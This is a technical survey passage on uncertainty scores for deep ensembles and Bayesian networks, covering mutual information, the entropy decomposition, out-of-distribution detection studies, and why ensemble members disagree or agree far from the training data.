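- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Practitioners read it as total uncertainty, whatever the source.
- Average member entropy, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), is high when the individual members are undecided. They read it as aleatoric uncertainty.
- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus average member entropy. They read it as epistemic uncertainty.
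- Class variance, (1/K) Σₖ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ² − p̄ₖ²], is the variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over classes. It is another measure of their disagreement.

The name "mutual information" comes from a thought experiment. Pick a member at random, then draw a class according to its probabilities. The mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning which member it was. An equivalent formula, which Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give for finite ensembles, is

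I = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It cannot exceed log K or log M, the entropy of a uniform random choice among M members.

The following table gives the four scores, in nats where they are entropies, for three extreme cases with two classes.

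| | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All members at 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half certain of each class | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Predictive entropy separates the first case from the other two, but only mutual information or class variance separates the second from the third. A scrawled digit for which every member spreads its probability over several classes resembles the second case, and an unfamiliar input on which members extrapolate differently resembles the third.

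When the members nearly agree, mutual information and variance are closely related. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a second-order expansion of mutual information in which each class contributes half its variance divided by its mean probability. The same variance therefore counts fifty times as much for a class with mean probability 0.01 as for one with mean probability 0.5. The expansion is unreliable when members that are each fully confident split between two classes. It gives 0.5 nats regardless of how many members choose each class, while the true mutual information can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.69 nats.

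### The scores far along a ray

Since each member becomes certain of its vote far along almost any ray, average member entropy tends to zero. Predictive entropy and mutual information therefore approach the same value, the entropy of the vote shares v₁, …, v_K:

I → H(v) = −Σ vₖ log vₖ.

Class variance tends to (1 − Σ vₖ²)/K. The five-member example with slopes 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 approaches these limits as follows.

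| | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.684 | 0.541 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Average member entropy | 0.665 | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.019 | 0.403 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Class variance | 0.009 | 0.143 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Predictive entropy falls along this ray while mutual information rises. At α = 1, nearly all the uncertainty comes from members that are individually uncertain. By α = 30, it comes almost entirely from the one member that predicts the other class. With intercepts of 3 instead of 0, predictive entropy also rises, from 0.16 at α = 1 towards the same limit of 0.50.

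Average member entropy is a poor warning far from the training data because it tends to zero there. A value near zero normally marks an easy input, so a user who relied on this score would rank a far-away input as safer than almost anything in the training set. Mutual information avoids this error only if the members predict different classes. If they all predict the same class, all four scores tend to zero, as they would for an ordinary input that every member classifies with certainty.

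With five members and ten classes, the votes can split in only seven ways.

| Votes | Confidence | Mutual information (nats) | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.048 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.064 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.072 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.080 |

Mutual information distinguishes a 3–2 split from a 3–1–1 split, which have the same confidence. But far along a ray, with these numbers of members and classes, mutual information and class variance rank the seven splits in the same order, so any threshold on one has an exact counterpart on the other. The ceiling of 1.61 nats is log 5, so five certain members cannot reach the 2.30 nats of entropy that a uniform prediction over ten classes would have.

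For a large two-class ensemble with Gaussian slopes, mutual information tends to 0.69 nats at a slope ratio of 0, 0.44 at 1, 0.11 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. The same formulas hold for Monte Carlo dropout.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies more generally which uncertainty values a finite set of equally weighted members can attain, depending on the numbers of members and classes. It connects these values to epistemic uncertainty collapse, in which the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls even though the training data are as limited as before. A unanimous vote far from the data also lowers this estimate.

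### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

When members disagree far along a ray, each is typically certain of its own prediction. How mutual information scores this kind of disagreement is disputed. Wimmer and colleagues describe a learner's knowledge in a two-class problem by its belief about θ, the true probability of class 1. A learner that knows nothing might consider every θ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Its predictive entropy is then 1 bit, made up of 0.28 bits of mutual information and 0.72 bits of average member entropy. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that is sure the outcome is deterministic but gives equal odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this second learner knows more than the first, so mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

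They set out several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, three of which matter here:

1. It should be greatest for the uniform belief.
2. It should not fall, or in a stricter version should rise, when the belief spreads out around the same mean.
3. It should stay the same when the belief shifts to a different mean without changing shape.

Mutual information lacks the first property, as the example shows, and also the third. Wimmer and colleagues give 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over θ from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

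Their claim that mutual information also lacks the second property is wrong. Spreading a belief around a fixed mean leaves predictive entropy unchanged but lowers the average member entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it rises. Their example compares beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so it does not test a spread around a fixed mean.

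The strict version of the second property also contradicts the first. If each θ in the uniform belief is replaced by a fully certain prediction, 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same and the belief spreads out into an even split between θ = 0 and θ = 1. A measure with the strict second property must score this split above the uniform belief, so the uniform belief cannot have the highest score.

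*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats all three objections and instead adopts a variance score that it describes as free of these violations. The score comes from *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and sums the variances of the classes instead of averaging them. Variance does stay the same when a belief shifts. But it fails the first property, as mutual information does, because the variance of θ is 0.25 for the even split and 0.083 for the uniform belief.

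Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, take the opposite view of the even split. They imagine a machine with a button that nobody has pressed yet. The button always lights the same lamp, either red or green. One press would settle every later prediction, so they consider epistemic uncertainty to be highest before that press. In their view, epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the plausible models' predictions differ, not on how many models are plausible.

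For inputs far from the data, neither description of the learner fits well. The members make confident predictions, as if the outcome were deterministic, but their confidence comes from linear extrapolation rather than evidence. A high score for a split vote is a useful warning, but its size indicates little about how much the ensemble has yet to learn, since it depends only on how a few members happen to vote.

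Schweighofer and colleagues have a different complaint about mutual information. It compares each member with the averaged prediction, as if the average were the true model, although there may be no plausible model that makes that prediction. They propose comparing the members with one another, using the expected pairwise divergence

(1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(pₘ ‖ pₙ).

This equals mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ). The reverse mutual information is infinite when members assign probability 1 to different classes, as in the even split.

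*Know Your Limits* proves that the other scores level off along a ray, but the pairwise divergence keeps growing when members disagree, because it still depends on the size of the slopes. If member m predicts class 1 and member n predicts class 2, n's probability for class 1 shrinks exponentially with distance, so KL(pₘ ‖ pₙ) grows in proportion to α. In the five-member example, the pairwise divergence grows like 0.136α, reaching about 4 nats at α = 30 and 41 at α = 300, while mutual information stays at 0.50. If all members predict the same class, the pairwise divergence also tends to zero.

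*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) disputes what such large values mean. It shows that scores which reverse the usual order of the two distributions, including the reverse mutual information, equal a standard measure of disagreement plus a systematic gap between two ways of forming a central prediction. Under its assumptions, only the gap can make these scores infinite. The pairwise divergence contains the reverse mutual information, so a very large value may reflect this gap as well as the members' disagreement, which affects how to interpret the score but not its use as an alarm.

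Other papers accept mutual information with reservations. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats it as an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, but warns that the estimate can be far off. It recommends deriving a score from the decision at hand and the consequences of errors. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that mutual information has drawbacks but keeps it because of its popularity, conceptual foundation and practical success. In November 2026, the paper on the software library *probly* still described the entropy decomposition as standard practice for such ensembles.

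### Do the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

If average member entropy measured only aleatoric uncertainty, it should not fall steadily with more training data, because the inputs remain ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of the MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, average member entropy was high at first and fell as the training set grew. They also trained classifiers to tell upright rectangles from flat ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Under the Laplace approximation, almost all of the rise in uncertainty was in mutual information, while in the deep ensemble average member entropy rose too, so the split between the two components depended on the method as well as the input.

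In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the separation on a larger scale. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the 12 methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, they measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores across images. Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

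Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, using disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They also paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the score of a detector that measures distance from the training data in the network's features, and these two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. They concluded that the high correlations came from the decomposition, not the dataset.

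Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) challenge this inference in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They define true epistemic uncertainty as regret, the extra loss a prediction incurs compared with the best possible prediction for that input. They measured it on datasets with repeated human labels, including CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10H, true aleatoric uncertainty and regret had a correlation of 0.87. Good estimates of the two would also be strongly correlated, so a high correlation does not prove that a decomposition has failed.

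Their results don't vindicate the decomposition either. On two datasets where total loss and regret ordered the inputs differently, they searched for the best weighted combination of each method's aleatoric and epistemic scores. On a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random), the median combination was still 0.40 and 0.28 away from optimal, and these gaps were only 4% and 9% smaller than with the better single score.

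The correlations between scores near the data may not persist further out. Along a ray, average member entropy tends to zero, but mutual information may not. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder divergence in ten-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. Many of the scores had high rank correlations on CIFAR-10 test images, but the correlations were mostly weak on photographs from another collection.

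### Tests of what the scores are good for

If the members are an accurate sample of the models that might be true, mutual information equals the expected regret of the averaged prediction under the log loss, −log p̄ₖ for the correct class k. For the 3–1–1 split far along a ray, the loss is 0.51 nats if the majority's class is correct and 1.61 if one of the other two is. Weighting these losses by the votes gives 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.95, the mutual information.

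The calculation assumes that the correct class received at least one vote. If it received none, its averaged probability tends to zero and the loss grows without bound, while mutual information stays at 0.95. In the extreme case of a unanimous vote for the wrong class, the loss is still unbounded but mutual information is zero.

Most studies have only one label per input and so cannot compute regret. Instead, they judge epistemic scores by how well the scores detect OOD inputs. Paplhám and colleagues compared the two standards by ranking 14 uncertainty methods under each. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by regret correlated at 0.18 with the ranking on OOD images similar to the training data and at 0.04 with the ranking on more distant ones. Two runs of the regret test correlated at 0.93, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the mismatch.

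The median correlation between the regret and OOD rankings was 0.21 on eight other image collections, leaving out those with unstable rankings. On a dataset of faces with age estimates, it was 0.64 for similar OOD images and 0.47 for distant ones. The study used one network architecture per dataset and treated the annotators' labels as the truth.

The mismatch has a theoretical explanation. The best possible OOD score is the probability density of an input under the OOD source divided by its density under the training source. Regret depends on the classes and the classifier's loss, but this ratio does not. A familiar input can have high regret, and an unfamiliar one can have low regret if the classifier happens to extrapolate correctly. Low mutual information may therefore be a fair estimate of regret on some unfamiliar inputs and still fail to flag them as OOD.

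Disagreement scores are not always the best OOD detectors. Studies usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random normal one. In their 2024 study, Schweighofer and colleagues tested 16 pairings of normal and OOD image collections. An epistemic score came first in only one, and total and aleatoric scores did better overall. On CIFAR-10 images with increasing artificial corruption, however, epistemic scores did best at intermediate levels. The strong results for aleatoric scores do not extend to scaled inputs, where average member entropy tends to zero.

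The choice of formula also matters when the scores come from the same members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, computed six epistemic scores from the same member predictions, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. They used six kinds of model, including five-member deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, and trained each ten times per setting.

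Three of the scores treat the members as a sample. Besides mutual information and the variance summed over classes, these include a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members lie from the single prediction closest to all of them. The other three work with a credal set, here the set of all predictions in which each class probability lies between the lowest and highest values that any member gives it:

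- The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.
- The generalised Hartley measure is a weighted average of the logarithms of the sizes of groups of classes, with weights derived from the set.
- The maximum mean imprecision is the widest range of probability that the set allows for any group of classes.

The table gives their average AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (FMNIST) as OOD inputs. The last column gives each score's limit far along a ray, which follows from its formula when every member is certain.

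| Score | SVHN | FMNIST | Limit far along a ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.766 | 0.864 | Entropy of the vote shares |
| Variance summed over classes | 0.769 | 0.847 | 1 minus the sum of squared vote shares |
| Wasserstein distance, per member | 0.817 | 0.873 | 1 minus the largest vote share |
| Entropy difference | 0.780 | 0.874 | Log of the number of classes with votes |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.830 | 0.880 | Log of the number of classes with votes |
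| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.804 | 0.863 | 1 if any votes differ, otherwise 0 |

The generalised Hartley measure was best on both OOD collections, beating mutual information by 0.064 on the house numbers. But when Wang and colleagues used the scores to decide which ordinary CIFAR-10 images to leave unclassified, the Wasserstein distance was best, though all six scores performed within 0.006 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The generalised Hartley measure also becomes impractical with many classes, because it runs over all 2ᴷ groups of K classes.

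Far along a ray, the credal scores depend on which classes received votes but not on how many votes each received. With 1,000 dropout masks, one mask that disagrees with the rest raises the generalised Hartley measure from 0 to log 2 (0.69 nats), but raises mutual information only to 0.008 nats. The credal scores are therefore more sensitive to rare disagreement, but they also depend more on how many masks the user draws. If all the masks agree, all six scores are zero.

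## When separately trained networks disagree far from the data

An ensemble can flag a distant input only if its members predict different classes there. The members of a standard deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. Whether these differences change the predictions far from the data depends on what training leaves undetermined about the networks' behavior there.

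### Weights that the training data leave free

The simplest case is a linear model with two classes, whose logit gap is z = w·x. The loss on a training example xᵢ depends on the weights only through w·xᵢ, so each step of gradient descent changes w by a linear combination of the training inputs. As in linear regression, each ensemble member keeps its random starting weights in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs.

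Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and every training input lies on the first axis, so that its second coordinate is zero. The labels are noisy, and the loss is lowest when the first weight is 2. All members learn this value. Their second weights stay where they started, and these starting values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. On a ray at an angle θ from the first axis, a member's slope is

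s = 2 cos θ + w₂ sin θ,

which has mean 2 cos θ and standard deviation 0.5 sin θ. The slope ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is 4/tan θ. The last column of the table gives the share of votes for class 1 in a very large ensemble.

| Angle from the first axis | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Slope ratio | Limiting vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
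| 45° | 1.41 | 0.35 | 4.0 | above 0.999 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| 80° | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Along a ray at 45°, the unfamiliar second coordinate changes as much as the familiar first one, yet practically all members vote for the same class. They disagree about the effect of the second coordinate, but the effect they all learned for the first outweighs that disagreement. The limiting confidence falls below 0.9 only within about 18 degrees of the second axis, which covers a fifth of all directions.

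With more coordinates, let w* be the part of the weights that the members learn in common, ν the standard deviation of each starting weight, and Pu the part of a direction u that the training inputs do not span. The slope ratio along u is then

w*·u / (ν‖Pu‖).

Disagreement requires a direction that is new, a starting spread that is not too small, and a learned slope that is not too large.

### Weight decay and separable classes

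Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The data counteract this shrinkage only in the directions they span. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, a weight the data don't constrain loses 0.005% of its value per step. Over 20,000 steps, the standard deviation of the second weight in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.18, and the limiting vote share at 80° rises from 0.76 to 0.97. After 100,000 steps, the standard deviation is 0.003, and the members seriously disagree only within about a tenth of a degree of the second axis.

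On the second axis itself, the members' limiting predictions are still evenly split, because the remaining weights have random signs. But each member's logit gap now grows so slowly that its predicted probabilities stay close to 50/50 until the input is several hundred units away. At moderate distances, the ensemble's confidence is low because each member's own prediction is near 50/50, so predictive entropy is high while mutual information is close to zero.

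Agreement also increases when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite weights, because scaling up a correct separator always lowers it further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

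where ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the one that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training points. For almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The theorem holds for any starting point, so the weight vectors of all members turn towards the same direction.

Suppose the classes in the two-dimensional example are now separable and the nearest training points lie at +1 and −1 on the first axis. Then ŵ = (1, 0), and each member's first weight grows roughly like log t while its second keeps its random starting value. As the learned weight outgrows the random starting values, the limiting vote share at 80° rises from about 0.95 after 100 steps to above 0.999 after 10,000.

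This happens slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance between the normalised weights and their limit typically shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. In the example, halving the range of directions in which members disagree requires squaring the number of steps. Practical training stops long before the limit, so some disagreement remains. The result is also specific to gradient descent. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, can favour a different separator.

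The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted settings, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed. If each ensemble member has learned different features in its hidden layers, the maximum-margin separators built on those features also differ. How much a deep ensemble reduces overconfidence far from the data therefore depends a lot on how different its members' learned functions are.

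### Different weights and different functions

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) explains why ensembles work well by the many separate low regions in a deep network's loss. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, networks with different random seeds settle in distinct regions separated by high-loss barriers. A method that spreads its weights around a single solution, such as the Laplace approximation, explores only one of these regions.

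However, two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but leaves every prediction the same. A barrier between two sets of weights therefore does not prove that the networks would give different predictions on a distant input.

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network by a positive number α has the same effect as dividing all its biases by α and multiplying the resulting logits by α. As α grows, the divided biases become negligible, so a member's vote far out on the ray through a point x near the data is the class it would predict for x if all its biases were zero.

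Scaled training images are therefore a hard case for ensembles. If the members have no biases, each predicts the same class for αx as for x, however large α is. All members have learned the correct class of a training image, so they also agree on its scaled version. Biases weaken this link, since networks that agree on x may disagree once their biases are removed, but training on the same image still favors agreement. Scaling a digit also leaves its black background pixels black, so the free weights on those pixels contribute nothing to the output.

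### What remains of the starting function in wide networks

Very wide networks allow a more complete calculation. Under suitable conditions, a wide network's weights move so little during training that its output is almost linear in the weights. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this approximation to trace where ensemble variance comes from. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. After training with squared error, the network computes

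f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)[y − f₀(X)], with Q(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹,

where f₀ is the random function before training, X the training inputs and y their targets. The bracket contains the starting function's errors on the training data, and Q(x) determines how the corrections for these errors carry over to x.

In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for all members, so they all apply the same Q. They still differ in

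f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X),

the part of the starting function that the corrections do not cancel. This difference is zero at the training inputs and generally not zero elsewhere. For a linear model it reduces to the starting weights' contribution along Px, the unspanned part of the input.

The effect of ReLU is easy to see in a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single training input. In this example, the training input has length 1 and a target logit gap of 2, and the starting function has standard deviation 1 at inputs of length 1. The known kernels for this network give the following slopes in the infinite-width limit.

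| Angle from the training input | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 135° | −0.13 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The members agree completely on the ray through the training input but not at all on the opposite ray. A hidden unit without a bias that is on for x is off for −x, so training on x does not change any unit that affects the output on the opposite ray. Linear models in the same situation would all have slope −2 there and predict the other class. ReLU networks can therefore disagree more than linear models. But this example has one training input, and a realistic training set constrains the function in many more directions.

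At finite width, the kernel also varies between members, which adds a second source of disagreement. Its contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Kobayashi and colleagues separated the two sources on a small two-dimensional regression problem, using 300 networks with 512 hidden units. The variance from the starting function depended mostly on the distance to the data points, while the variance from the kernel depended on the angle to them.

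They then removed one source at a time in fully trained networks. They removed the starting function by subtracting the untrained network's output. To keep only the starting function, they gave all members identical trainable weights and added a different untrained network to each. The table shows the AUROC for detecting OOD images using the variance of each version. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

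| Network and training data | OOD images | Ordinary ensemble | Starting function removed | Only starting function varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, squared error | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10, squared error | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | House numbers | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | LSUN | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |

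The source of the randomness made a large difference in the small networks, though not always in the same direction. In the wide residual network with cross-entropy, which is closest to normal practice, the differences were at most 0.008 and often within the variation between runs. The starting function therefore explains disagreement well where the linear approximation holds, but it seems to matter less in deployed networks. The OOD images were ordinary pictures rather than inputs far along a ray.

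### Does ensemble variance measure missing data?

Disagreement could increase with distance from the data and still measure something other than a lack of data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, examined this for random-feature models, in which the hidden layer is random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. Each ensemble member has a different random hidden layer, with more hidden units than there are training examples, so it can fit the data exactly. Each member uses the exact fit with the smallest output weights.

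Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such members equals one infinitely wide model with the same kind of features. The variance of the members around their average is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much a prediction would change if the model were made wider. Its definition does not include how much the prediction would change with more data.

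In one special case the two coincide. If the features behave like independent Gaussian variables, the variance at an input x is

r²(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of hidden units, N the number of training examples and ‖h‖ a measure of the complexity of the infinitely wide solution. The factor r²(x) is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model that becomes less certain away from the data. Only this factor depends on x, so the ensemble and the Gaussian process rank inputs in the same order.

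Real ReLU features are not Gaussian. In a test with 6 training points and 200 ReLU units, Dern and colleagues found that the two kinds of uncertainty differed substantially across the input range. Their proof covers arbitrarily close approximations of ReLU features, but not exact ones, which violate one of its assumptions. The theory also concerns regression, and the paper's experiments with fully trained networks compare predictions and errors rather than variance.

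The Gaussian formula still gives a rule of thumb for rays. The mean slope does not depend on D, while the standard deviation falls like 1/√(D − N − 1). Quadrupling the surplus of units, D − N − 1, therefore doubles the ratio of the mean slope to its standard deviation. If that ratio rises from 1 to 2 along a ray, the limiting confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98 with the same training data.

The random-feature members have no random starting function, because their output weights are the smallest that fit the data. So their variance disappears at infinite width, while the variance that Kobayashi and colleagues derive does not.

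### When random weights cause errors

The free weights that make networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs can also make their predictions less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but approximates Bayesian inference closely. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average of a residual network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single normally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was 25 points less accurate, with 44% compared to 69% for the single network.

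The border pixels of MNIST digits illustrate the cause. They are black (zero) in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. Bayesian inference therefore leaves the prior over these weights unchanged, and each sampled network draws them at random from that prior. If noise makes the border pixels nonzero at test time, every network multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result to its next layer.

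The same reasoning applies whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. In a convolutional layer, it applies to the small patches of the image that the filters process. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed that the sampled weights had practically the same distribution as the prior in directions where the data barely varied. Adding noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected a normally trained network.

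In a linear model, the random contributions from the unfamiliar part of the input have mean zero and cancel out when averaged, so they increase the variance but leave the mean logit unchanged. ReLU units prevent this cancellation by setting negative values to zero. If a unit has z = 0 and its border pixel takes the value c, its output is max(0, wc), where w is the random weight. The average output then rises to about 0.4c times the standard deviation of w. The averaged prediction therefore shifts as well as becoming more uncertain.

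A fully connected Bayesian network classified 98.2% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly but only 43.2% of digits with added noise. A normally trained network classified 98.5% and 70.6% correctly. With a convolutional architecture and one choice of prior, the Bayesian average did no better than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while a ten-member deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy on both.

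Deep ensembles avoid most of this damage because weight decay pushes the free weights towards zero. Even without weight decay, normal training remained competitive, since networks usually start with small weights. When Izmailov and colleagues widened the range of the starting weights from ±0.001 to ±1, accuracy on most kinds of corrupted digits fell.

The small free weights that make deep ensembles robust here also limit their disagreement. With these weights, a noisy border has little effect on any member's output, so all members can classify the digit correctly, but the border has equally little effect when the image contains no digit. A remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose for Bayesian networks has the same effect. It gives first-layer weights a smaller prior variance in directions where the training data vary little. On digits with added noise, it raised the accuracy of a convolutional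 network from 32.7% to 58.3%.

The value of this trade depends on what happens to uncertain inputs. Disagreement on a noisy digit takes some time but may prevent an error if a person reviews the image, and it lowers accuracy if the system must answer. The accuracies alone are not enough to judge which is preferable, because they don't show whether the Bayesian average was at least uncertain about the images it got wrong.

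### Disagreement in larger models

The theory of wide networks predicts that part of the disagreement shrinks as networks get wider. Kirsch (2025) measured this in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, using ten-member ensembles trained on MNIST. He widened a network with two hidden layers by factors of up to 128 and computed the average mutual information on test digits and on pictures of clothing. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing the digits from the clothing.

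| Width factor | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half, but detection improved slightly because disagreement on digits fell even more. A user loses nothing here by resetting the threshold for each model, but keeping the smaller model's threshold would mean accepting more of the clothing. However, Kirsch cites experiments by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detecting OOD images as they grew.

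As an explanation, Kirsch suggests that a wide network already acts like an ensemble because each layer sums over many units, so an ensemble of such networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. He split 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treated each group's average as one member. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers fell, and detection of those images became somewhat worse. The fall in mutual information is expected, since the average of 12 independent networks has one twelfth of the variance of a single network.

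It is less certain whether the same thing happens inside a single wide network. Kirsch trained masks to extract ten different subnetworks from one network with width factor 64. On the clothing images, the subnetworks' mutual information was 0.086, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the full width. This shows that one large network contains subnetworks that disagree. But the search rewarded masks for being different, so the result does not show that the network normally averages over such subnetworks. Kirsch presents that idea as a hypothesis.

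Kirsch also argues that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, so their disagreement disappears. This contradicts the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which the starting function leaves some variance even at infinite width. Both can be right only if the starting function is zero or training removes its influence. Kirsch's measurements fit the formula better, since mutual information levelled off between width factors 32 and 128, but three widths on one dataset are weak evidence about the infinite-width limit.

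### Graph networks that barely disagree

The architecture can suppress disagreement even in networks of ordinary size. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, examined message-passing networks, which process graphs such as road maps, molecules or citations between papers. These networks repeatedly combine each node's representation with those of its neighbours. On most of eight datasets, five-member ensembles were only slightly better than single networks. In classification, ensembling raised the probability given to the correct labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known experiments on images. In regression, the typical gain was about 5%.

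Most of the gain in regression came from more accurate averages, not from better uncertainty estimates. Replacing the ensemble's variance with that of a randomly chosen member gave almost the same score on two of three datasets. Mutual information in the classification tasks rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The members also agreed too much on test data that differed from the training data, and the gain in likelihood on that data stayed below 3%.

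The members had different weights. Averaging those weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, which would not happen if the weights were nearly identical. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the members reached solutions in separate regions of the loss that compute almost the same function, so their predictions varied little.

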